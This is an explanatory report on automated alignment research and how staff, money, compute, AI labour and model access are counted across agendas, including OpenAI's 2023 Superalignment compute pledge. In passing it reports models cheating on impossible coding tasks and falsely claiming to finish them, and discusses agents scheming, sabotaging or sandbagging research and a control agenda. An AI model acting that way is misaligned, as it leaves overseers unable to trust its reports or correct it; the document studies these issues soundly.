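# Automated alignment research and its share of alignment resources

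## What is being compared

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, act as their developers and users intend. It is needed because developers train a large language model on a vast body of text and then adjust it, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out afterwards how it behaves. The resulting model may flatter its users, cheat on tests or give false accounts of its own work without its developers noticing. In automated alignment research, AI systems do a substantial part of the research, under any degree of human direction.

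The main argument for automating alignment research is speed. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about a period in which AI systems rapidly improve other AI systems while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans". Those humans would run out of time unless the problem turned out to need little work or developers held back.

Automated work draws on the same staff, money and computing power as older lines of alignment research. Researchers call such a line an agenda: a body of work, often spread over several organisations, with a shared method or aim. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly catalogue of the field, describes dozens of them. The main families are these:

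- Training on feedback: people, or other models, rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers that score well.
- Interpretability: researchers study what happens inside a model, as opposed to what it outputs.
- Scalable oversight: researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided, for example by having two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
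- Evaluations: testers measure what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it deceives them or underperforms on purpose.
- Theory: mathematicians and philosophers try to work out what an artificial agent is, and what it would mean for one to be aligned.

These families overlap. Arb Research lists one paper on model-auditing agents under both reverse engineering, a branch of interpretability, and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to see how it fails. Automation makes the sorting harder still, because the term describes who does the work rather than its subject.

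### Three things under one name

People use the phrase "automated alignment research" for at least three activities, and the same budget can look large or tiny depending on which one a writer means.

In the broadest sense, automated alignment research includes any use of AI as a tool, whatever the research agenda. Interpretability researchers, for instance, commonly show a language model the pieces of text that activate a neuron and ask it to describe the pattern. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that people still decide which experiments to run in such work, and the model automates only the analysis. If this counts as automation, nearly every alignment team probably qualifies, since writing code with an AI assistant is a similar use of AI.

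Other writers reserve the phrase "automated alignment research" for projects run by agents. An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps, running code and reading the results to decide what to do next. Haklay and colleagues built one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it a circuit to explain, meaning a set of components inside a model that together perform some task. In each round the agent read the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, until it was ready to state what a component does. Carlsmith describes a much more advanced stage, the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term borrowed from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. At that stage, AI labour safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. This would not make people redundant, and Carlsmith distinguishes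 it from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good.

Another category is research on trustworthiness, which examines whether anyone should believe what the agents report. People can do all of this work without automating anything. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue for it in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They imagine one generation of agents helping to gather evidence that the next generation is not scheming, that is, not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The evidence is used to estimate a probability, and a company deploys the new agents if the estimate looks good enough. They worry that the estimate can be badly wrong even when no agent is sabotaging anything. Many steps in alignment research have no clear standard of success, and human judgement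 is systematically flawed on some of them. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. In other sciences, later experiments usually expose such errors, but in alignment research they might come to light only after the company has deployed a misaligned system.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary research because the tasks had no honest solution, but a research programme will also contain problems that nobody can solve as posed. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute, quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, regards good conduct in a chat window as very little evidence about systems that work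 far more independently.

Published human work is an imperfect benchmark for agents, because the underlying model may have memorised the published answers and those answers may be wrong. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations with those of human experts on six circuits from the literature, and the agent looked competitive. But the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial cues. The human answers also had problems. Earlier researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word fragment just before the current one, but across 150 new examples the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

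Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, instead divides the work by task into empirical research, conceptual research, and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. His division is better for predicting what agents will soon be able to do, and he expects designing and running experiments to come first. For tracing resources, though, it matters more whether a budget pays for tools, for agents or for checking the agents, and each of his three types could involve any of those.

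### Who gets the credit

An interpretability project from August 2026 shows how much the choice of what to compare matters. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of four agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7 in the project's case studies. People supply the topic, objectives and success criteria. A hypothesis agent proposes explanations, drawing on a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work. An experiment agent turns each proposal into code using 32 standard methods. A verification agent checks that the reported results come from completed runs and hold up under other methods, datasets or models. An iteration agent, along with a separate review by GPT-5.4, decides whether to send the work back for another round.

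In one case study, the agents investigated how a model keeps facts apart from other people's beliefs. A model told that James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles may give Los Angeles as the real venue, or may give the real venue when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, the agents found a single component that mattered for questions about beliefs. Switching it off cut accuracy on those questions from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on factual questions stayed at 0.71.

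This is a familiar kind of interpretability research, which finds a component and disables it to see what breaks, but it is also automated alignment research because agents formed the hypotheses and ran the experiments. The paper has twenty authors at six universities. A census by subject would count all twenty under interpretability, a census by type of worker would count them under automation, and one that used both headings would count each person twice. None of these totals would include the agents. Part of the project also falls outside alignment, since another of its four case studies steers scientific models towards desired biological outcomes. Wang and colleagues also did a little research on trustworthiness when they tested the system by having it reproduce 16 existing papers, with human experts among the markers.

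Headcounts also mislead because they don't measure how much research the agents did. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) also presents a system whose agents propose and test explanations for a model's internal features, but it has two authors rather than twenty.

Many of the examples come from interpretability because, as Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving argue in *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a computer can often verify progress there automatically, which gives agents a definite goal. They contrast this with areas such as the study of power-seeking, which offer no such check. However, Haklay and colleagues found memorised answers and doubtful labels, which suggests that verification is harder than this argument implies. Still, if agents enter one agenda well before the others, the totals for that agenda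 and for automation will overlap heavily. Automation also overlaps with research on training. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, for example, agents retrained models to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. The only sound way to count these projects is to record what each one studies separately from who or what does the work.

### What a research programme spends

Five kinds of resource matter, and they have no common unit. People are measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time or the same amount of part-time work. Money is measured in dollars or pounds. Compute, the processing power for training, running and experimenting on models, is measured in chip-hours. AI labour, the research work that agents do, is measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), agent-hours or the cost of running the agents.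 Access to unreleased models has no natural unit, because a researcher either has it or does not.

More funding adds researchers only if there are qualified people to hire. Alignment is a young field, and Carlsmith notes that it has few experts who could give feedback on an agent's work and few finished examples for an agent to learn from. A funder can double its budget quickly, but it takes years to train someone to judge whether an alignment experiment is informative.

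AI labour looks far easier to buy. In one Anthropic experiment, nine agents working in parallel did 800 hours of research over five days for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. That price covers tokens and model training, but not the pay of the staff who chose the problem, set up the scoring and read the results.

An agent-hour also has no fixed value. The agents of Haklay and colleagues made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component, but did only about as well as the same model did when it read a fixed batch of results once and answered. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, by contrast, report an improvement over one-shot explanations. Both results can be true because the two studies used different tasks and measures, but together they show that hours of AI labour don't measure how much research was done.

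Ten copies of one model also can't be counted like ten researchers. Researchers with different educations make somewhat different mistakes, but the copies share the same weights (the numbers set in training), so Bowkis and colleagues expect their errors to be more correlated. Under a standard statistical formula, if all errors have the same variance and any two have correlation *r*, the average of *n* estimates is only as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the average of a hundred agents' estimates would be about as precise as the average of two independent estimates.

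Agents need compute both to run and to carry out the experiments they design. If a team has plenty of tokens but too few chips for training runs, its agents will wait in a queue. Inside an AI company, the same chips could also train or serve commercial models, so a company that promises compute to a safety team gives up some commercial use of it, which the team's salary budget does not show.

Access is the hardest resource to replace, because only a model's developer can grant it. Arb Research lists a case in which Transluce, an independent research group, investigated the truthfulness of OpenAI's o3 model before its release, but most outsiders work with whatever is public. The Mechanist agents found the confusion between facts and beliefs in GPT, Gemini and Claude as well as in open models. To trace how the relevant components form during training, they needed copies of a model saved along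 the way, which more money or agent-hours would not have obtained for the commercial models. Wang and colleagues therefore used Pythia and OLMo, whose developers publish such copies.

### Pledged, committed, delivered

Announcements about alignment funding tend to give one large number. It helps to separate what the company, government or philanthropist pledged, what it committed, what it delivered, and how much of the delivered amount went to automating alignment research. Resources are pledged when the funder announces them, committed when it signs a grant agreement or formally assigns a budget, staff or chips, and delivered when researchers actually have them for the stated purpose.

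Suppose a foundation announces $50 million for alignment research. Two years later it has signed agreements for $20 million and paid out $12 million, of which $2 million went to projects where agents did much of the work. Its contribution to automated alignment research so far is $2 million, although any of the other figures could accurately be reported as alignment funding. The same distinctions apply to labour and compute. An advertised post is only pledged labour until a researcher starts work, and a compute quota counts as delivered once the team can run jobs on it. A figure for automation should also specify the activity, because spending $2 million on coding assistants is different from spending it on agent-run projects or on research on trustworthiness.

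A plan counts as well resourced only once its resources have been delivered. This strict rule will undervalue a young programme whose money is on its way. But a pledge does not provide compute, money, staff or time, and Carlsmith lists shortages of these among the ways an effort could fail even after AI systems are good enough to do the research.

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem or agenda already has, taken as a sign of how much an added unit would help. It also has to be judged separately for each resource, because an agenda with more than enough agent-hours may still lack people who can tell whether the agents are right.

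## Counting researchers by agenda

Outsiders have tried harder to count people than any other alignment resource. Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, and AI companies rarely disclose the size of their teams, so outsiders have to estimate the number from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published papers. The two most detailed attempts date from late 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) counts people by organisation, while Arb Research estimated how many people work on each research agenda. Neither lists automated alignment research as a separate category.

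Both counts cover technical AI safety, which is somewhat broader than alignment. McAleese includes companies that work on AI security, for example, and Arb Research includes tests of whether models contain information on how to make biological weapons.

### Earlier maps

Earlier maps of the field recorded who worked on each agenda, but not how much. AI Watch, an online database last updated in June 2024, has a table of the people and organisations associated with each agenda. Under iterated amplification, an early proposal for supervising AI systems using other AI systems, it lists Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, and gives OpenAI as the organisation, although Amodei left OpenAI years ago and co-founded Anthropic. Christiano is also listed under debate. The table helps readers trace an idea to the people behind it, but it doesn't distinguish someone who wrote one paper on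 an agenda from someone who works on it every day.

McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the field at about 300 FTEs in technical work and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. One row covered people who post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. A reader pointed out that most of them were not independent. Four or five of that year's top authors worked at organisations already in the estimate, such as DeepMind. McAleese then looked up every author from the previous six months or so and arrived at an "Other" group of about 80 people.

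### A list of organisations

For the 2025 count, McAleese listed about 70 technical organisations and gave each a founding year, a category and an estimated number of FTEs. He looked at each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work, and describes the final figure as "an intuitive guess" based on these. The estimates add up to about 600 technical FTEs, and a similar list of non-technical organisations adds up to about 500 FTEs.

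The technical field appears to have doubled in three years, but some of the growth comes from a change of method. McAleese added organisations to the list, and he now assumes that each has had its present staff since its founding. His current table therefore gives 386 technical FTEs for 2022 rather than 300, which reduces the growth since then to 56%. The assumption inflates earlier counts, for example by giving Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, its first year. The true growth is therefore probably above 56%, but the table doesn't show by how much.

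One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up. In 2022 he thought that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but his newer data put the number above 100. The reader suggested that if McAleese tends to discover people several years late, he may be undercounting the present by 50 to 100%, which would put the real total between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the revision comes from a change in his assumptions, so the reader's correction is probably too large.

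The active organisations in each of his categories add up as follows:

| Category | FTEs | Largest organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29) |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | David Krueger's group (15) |
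| AI security | 21 | Palisade Research (6), Realm Labs (6) |
| Eleven smaller categories | 60 | Redwood Research (10) |
| All categories | 604 | |

The bottom of McAleese's table still shows an older total of 645. He has since removed a duplicate entry for Apart Research, and three of the organisations have closed.

Researchers working on automation could be in almost any category of this table. McAleese puts scalable oversight, a close relative of automated alignment research, in the miscellaneous category along with work on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). He also gives each organisation only one category, which obscures far more of the work on automation. He counts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs as interpretability, although only one of the thirteen safety teams that Arb Research lists there is the interpretability team. The Anthropic staff who set nine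 agents to work on an alignment problem would therefore count as interpretability researchers, if McAleese included them. Similar work would count as miscellaneous research at Google DeepMind and as language-model safety at OpenAI.

The lab figures also look low. One reader of McAleese's analysis was surprised by how small they were for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a comment on the same page put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more people rather than 30. McAleese explained that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and might be missing many employees who work on safety some of the time. The 2025 table also leaves out most independent researchers. It lists two individuals, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, but has no equivalent of the 2022 "Other" group. However, the table overcounts somewhat by including 20 FTEs at MATS, a programme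 that trains new researchers.

### Estimates for each agenda

Arb Research instead started from published work, collecting more than 3,000 links to papers and posts for its third review, which covers the year to November 2025. The team filtered the links with language models, went through the results by hand, and sorted about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas. Most entries also list names, known funders and an estimated number of FTEs, usually as a range. Ten friends working in AI safety reviewed the draft, and the team then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

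The table below gives estimates for some of the largest agendas, those most closely related to automation, and a few others for comparison. "Make AI solve it" is Arb Research's name for a group of five agendas.

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | over 500 | Train models on feedback about their output |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | Work out what computation a model's components perform |
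| Synthetic data for alignment | 50–150 | Train models on examples and ratings that AI systems produce |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | Break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts |
| Control | 5–50 | Get useful work from models that may be trying to subvert safety measures |
| Agent foundations | no estimate | Develop mathematical theories of agents and their goals |
| *Make AI solve it:* AI explanations of AIs | 15–30 | Build AI tools that explain and test other models |
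| *Make AI solve it:* weak-to-strong generalization | 2–20 | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones |
| *Make AI solve it:* LLM introspection training | 2–20 | Train models to explain their own internals |
| *Make AI solve it:* supervising AIs improving AIs | 1–10 | Keep track of AI systems that help to build their successors |
| *Make AI solve it:* debate | no estimate | Have AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge |
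| Black-box make-AI-solve-it | no estimate | Use existing models to improve and align later ones |

Despite its name, most of the "Make AI solve it" group is not about agents doing alignment research. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model provides the training signal for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for a person supervising a more capable system, and researchers study whether the strong model learns the intended task or copies the weak model's mistakes. Debate relies on the hope that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones, in which case a judge could get honest work from untrusted debaters. Research on supervising AIs that improve AIs starts from the fact that newer models learn partly from text written by older ones, so faults can spread from one generation to the next. All three agendas would help people decide whether to trust automated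 research, but researchers can pursue them without automating any research.

The other two agendas in the group are closer to automation in the broad sense, where AI is a research tool. Work on AI explanations of AIs includes automatic descriptions of what a model's neurons respond to, and an agent that searches a model for a specified behaviour. In introspection training, researchers teach a model to predict what good interpretability tools would find inside it, hoping it will learn to explain itself more generally. In both agendas a model supplies evidence, but people generally decide what to investigate.

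The entry that fits automated alignment research best is "Black-box make-AI-solve-it", which is listed outside the group, among the methods for training models on feedback. (A black-box method works with a model's behaviour, not its internals.) The entry has no estimate of its own. Arb Research may have meant the figure of over 500 to cover it, but that figure describes the teams that train models at most labs, so it doesn't show how many people work on automation. Even this entry is mostly about supervision. Of its twelve papers and posts, at least four are about debate, and only two, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* and *Automating AI Safety: What we can do today*, have titles that are clearly about automating safety research.

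The rest of the writing on automation is scattered through the review. The entries on synthetic data and neglected approaches cross-reference "automated alignment research", but no agenda has that name. Carlsmith's talk on the subject appears under supervising AIs that improve AIs, and Pfau and Irving's essay on the prospects for automation appears under "other interpretability". Arb Research lists Marius Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* under capability evaluations. *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, about AIs that deliberately underperform at research, is under sandbagging evaluations. These placements are reasonable in a review that sorts work by subject and method, but they mean that no set of rows can be added up to give a total for automated alignment research.

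### Why the rows do not add up

Adding Arb Research's FTE ranges across agendas may count some researchers more than once. A researcher who divides her week equally between two agendas should count as half in each, but Arb Research does not say that it divided people's time this way, and it says that the same people and work can appear in several places. Its methods section explains how the team found and sorted papers but not how it estimated the FTE ranges.

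The effect could be large for interpretability. Fourteen of Arb Research's entries on the inner workings of models have FTE estimates, which add up to 384–934, while McAleese counts 122 FTEs at interpretability organisations. Part of the gap comes from researchers at universities and labs whom McAleese puts in other categories or leaves out, but double counting must also contribute. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is listed in five of the fourteen entries. Two of those five, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60 FTEs, which suggests that Arb Research counted one group twice. The ten names include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who presumably spends little time on experiments.

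The same thing happens on a smaller scale in "Make AI solve it". The four agendas with estimates add up to 20 to 80 FTEs, but using that total as the size of the automation workforce would count some people twice and leave out many who are trying to automate alignment research. Jacob Steinhardt and Vincent Huang are named under both AI explanations and introspection training, and one paper on scaling laws for oversight appears under both weak-to-strong generalization and supervising AIs. The total also omits people working on debate or in the black-box entry unless they appear elsewhere.

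The ranges are also very wide. An estimate of 1–10 could mean one person or a small institute. If reverse engineering has 100 FTEs and weak-to-strong generalization has 20, the ratio is 5, but if they have 200 and 2, it is 100. Any argument that uses such ratios to show that an agenda is neglected is subject to the same uncertainty.

### One row as large as the field

Arb Research estimates in its review that iterative alignment has over 500 FTEs, equal to more than four fifths of McAleese's figure for the whole technical field.

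The two figures are compatible because they count different people. Arb Research's 500 are mainly members of post-training teams at AI companies, who adjust a model after its initial training so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and is pleasant to use. McAleese counts only 90 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta combined, so he must exclude most post-training staff. Arb Research also qualifies its own figure, saying that there are over 500 "in some sense".

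Whether these people do alignment research depends partly on the definition. They make models behave as their developers intend, but much of their work would happen anyway, because nobody would pay for an assistant that ignored instructions. Techniques that work on today's products may also fail on systems more capable than the people who rate their answers. A broad definition adds several hundred people to alignment research and makes automation look like a tiny part of it. But it would also include more automation, since the same teams could use AI systems to write or rate training examples. Synthetic data work alone is estimated at 50–150 FTEs.

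Commercial teams also publish little for their size. Arb Research lists 44 papers and posts on sparse coding, which has 50–100 FTEs, and 16 on methods for adjusting models after their initial training, so a count of papers would put sparse coding well ahead. Paper counts may also understate work on automation, some of which takes place inside companies that have commercial reasons to keep their methods private.

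### Limits and errors

Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in its review and says it lacks special expertise in almost all of the agendas. It used only public information, which it says puts it "off by some additional unknown factor". It tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but says it mostly found work that was already clear enough to write a paper about.

This is likely to affect automation more than older agendas. A team that builds agents for its own use has no obvious reason to write a paper about them, and a young organisation may have nothing to show yet. Jacques Thibodeau, for example, is named in the black-box entry, but his organisation, Coordinal Research, appears only in a short closing list of groups that were active but had no public technical output that year.

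The review does not collect funding figures. Most entries name some funders, and a few mention a sum, such as $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for the Center for AI Safety, which works on the values of language models. These scattered amounts do not show how much money went to any agenda, including automation.

At least one entry contained invented paper titles. It covered the work of AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked ideas in alignment. A reader who seems to work there reported that the links to all three papers in the entry were correct but the titles were not real. The entry also cited a nonexistent critique, with a placeholder instead of a web address. The reader suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique, and did not know how many other entries had the same problem. Arb Research has since corrected the titles and deleted the critique.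 The team had used language models to extract information about the links, one simple task at a time, and says it watched the results closely.

An FTE estimate can be right even if the paper title next to it is wrong. But readers could catch the invented titles by following the links, while the FTE ranges come with nothing to check them against. The ranges are good enough to show that far more people work on reverse engineering than on supervising AIs that improve AIs, but not to show whether an agenda grew by a third in a year.

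### Counts made in 2026

A more complete census may be on the way. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes an effort to find every organisation working on AI safety, whether through research, policy or training, and to determine or estimate its headcount and annual spending. The census covers the field just before a wave of new funding in 2026 and again relies almost entirely on public information. The paper gives no totals, but MATS is expected to publish them in a formal report later in the year. Spending figures would fill a gap in both 2025 counts. But the census can show how much goes to automation only if it also records what each organisation's staff and money are for.

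An outside estimate by Arb Research puts the share of staff who work on safety at five large labs below 5%, 3%, 3%, 2% and 1%. The labs are most likely, in order, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The third, for instance, expects to automate AI research fully by March 2028, which is OpenAI's target, and the fifth has accepted only the safety part of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as xAI did. The shares are "not counting the AIs", so they exclude any research that agents do.

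In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published another estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. The labs had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work, according to the version in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most about 3.4%. This fits Arb Research's percentages, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because both estimates depend on what people and companies make public.

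Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times as many as McAleese. Its much wider definition covered keeping AI tools secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis, as well as aligning them with human values. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" how many of its employees work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of every key team rather than a separate department. That may well be true, but it is very hard for an outsider to check.

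None of these counts separates people who work on automating alignment research from the rest of a lab's safety staff. Arb Research comes closest by listing a Google DeepMind engineering team that works on automated alignment research, but it does not give the team's size.

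## OpenAI: a fifth of its compute promised in 2023, and what followed

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it then had to a programme whose central aim was to automate alignment research. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead a new team called Superalignment. OpenAI disbanded the team less than eleven months later. The company now plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, with alignment as one of its uses.

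### The 2023 plan

The team worked on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever argued that existing alignment techniques rely on people being able to supervise the AI, and so would fail on such systems. They proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. People would have to align this first researcher, which could then help align increasingly capable systems.

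To train the first automated researcher, the team planned to have other AI systems help assess work that people find hard to judge. It would also study whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't. Other AI tools would search the trained model's behaviour and internals for problems. To test the whole process, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods detected them.

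Much of this plan is research on trustworthiness, and some of it uses AI only as a tool. So even if OpenAI had delivered all the promised compute, only part would have gone to agents doing alignment research.

According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), training AI systems to do alignment research was already one of three pillars of the work of Leike's previous team, most of which joined Superalignment. The scale and the deadline were new. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, or by July 2027. In a footnote, it set the demanding standard that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

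### What the wording allows

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Journalists interpreted this differently. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of everything the company would acquire. The Decoder wrote of 20% of "today's secured computing power", which is closer to the original. Leike left out the qualification when he posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire reported.

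The difference is very large for a fast-growing company. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute to use in the first year, and this amount triples every year. Over four years, that adds up to 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. A fifth of the first year's compute is 20 units, or 0.5% of the four-year total rather than 20%. If the company spreads those 20 units evenly over the four years, the team gets 5% of all compute in the first year and less than 0.2% in the fourth.

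OpenAI's wording could also mean a somewhat more generous promise. If "compute" means the chips rather than the work done on them, the team would keep a fifth of the original chips for all four years and get 20 units every year. The table compares these readings with a fifth of all compute, which a casual reader might expect.

| What the company promises | Units in years 1 to 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
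|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the first year's computing, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the original chips, kept for four years | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of all compute as the company grows | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 800 | 20% |

The tripling is only an assumption. If the company's compute didn't grow, a fifth of the original chips would equal a fifth of the total, and the faster it grows, the larger the gap between the two.

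"Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include capacity that OpenAI had contracted for but did not yet have. If the company in the example had already signed for all of the second year's 300 units, a fifth of its secured compute would be 80 units rather than 20.

OpenAI also left open who would use the compute. At the top of the announcement, just after introducing the new team, it promised the 20% to "this effort". Further down, it promised the 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence, called the team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under the broader wording, OpenAI could count compute that other teams used to work on the same problem.

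None of this shows that OpenAI meant to mislead. A fixed fifth of its 2023 compute would probably still have been far more than any alignment team outside the large labs had, and a company may reasonably hesitate to promise a share of chips it hasn't bought yet. But without a schedule and a number of chips or chip-hours, nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

### What the team received

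In the Fortune report *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) drew on accounts from about six people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from an ordinary research budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

OpenAI's researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between quarterly reviews. According to the sources, the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

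One source said OpenAI never set clear metrics for the 20%. Nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

This makes it hard to say how far OpenAI fell short. Kahn gives no figure for the compute the team used, and a team that was due 5% a year could truthfully say after ten months that it had received nothing close to 20%. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the last year, it would have owed very little by May 2024. But a team can't plan large experiments around a schedule it hasn't been told about, and it is hard to see why leaders would keep refusing requests for extra chips if they had set aside a reserve for the team. The most likely account is that OpenAI pledged a fifth, never formally committed it, and delivered an unknown but much smaller amount.

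In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the agenda now known as weak-to-strong generalization. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and complained publicly about the same problem. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

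Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. The sources said Sutskever played no part in running the team after that, so it lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, Sutskever's influence had not been enough to get the promised compute even while he helped run the team.

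The evidence for a shortage of compute is fairly strong, but the evidence for its size is weaker. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Leike supported the general complaint under his own name, although the posts that Kahn quotes don't mention the 20%. Quartz repeated Kahn's findings but relied on his reporting, so its article isn't separate confirmation.

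OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him for his work and said the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn does not report that they addressed the missing compute.

### Whether other teams continued the work

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was folding the team into its broader research, according to Goldman (2024). Both accounts may be accurate, but only Bloomberg's suggests that the programme continued elsewhere rather than ended.

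Arguably, moving the staff did not have to end the work. OpenAI had said from the beginning that it expected many teams to contribute, and researchers close to the people training new models may influence those models more than a separate group would. Altman and Brockman favoured a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which are easier to arrange when safety researchers and developers work together.

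But their reply to Leike also suggests a shift in focus. Kahn understood them to be putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to making future, more powerful models safe. OpenAI had created Superalignment for those future models, and had said that its work was in addition to existing efforts to make current products safer. More testing of current models is useful alignment research, but it doesn't replace a programme to build an automated alignment researcher.

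OpenAI also lost many of the people who might have carried on the programme. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left after Sutskever and Leike, among them the co-founder John Schulman, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. The list doesn't show how many people OpenAI hired in their place, and McAleese's estimate of 15 full-time-equivalent safety staff at the company in 2025 is too uncertain to establish the number.

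OpenAI continued to do alignment research and still says it wants to automate that research. But it is doubtful that the 2023 programme survived as a distinct effort with its own compute. Kahn names no team that took over the pledge.

### The research intern and the 2028 target

OpenAI set dates for a broader form of automation in October 2025. According to The Information, Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, said on a livestream that the company expected to have AI systems doing intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, citing the technology site Engadget, attributes the same deadlines to Altman.

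On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the earlier target. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a "research intern" as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

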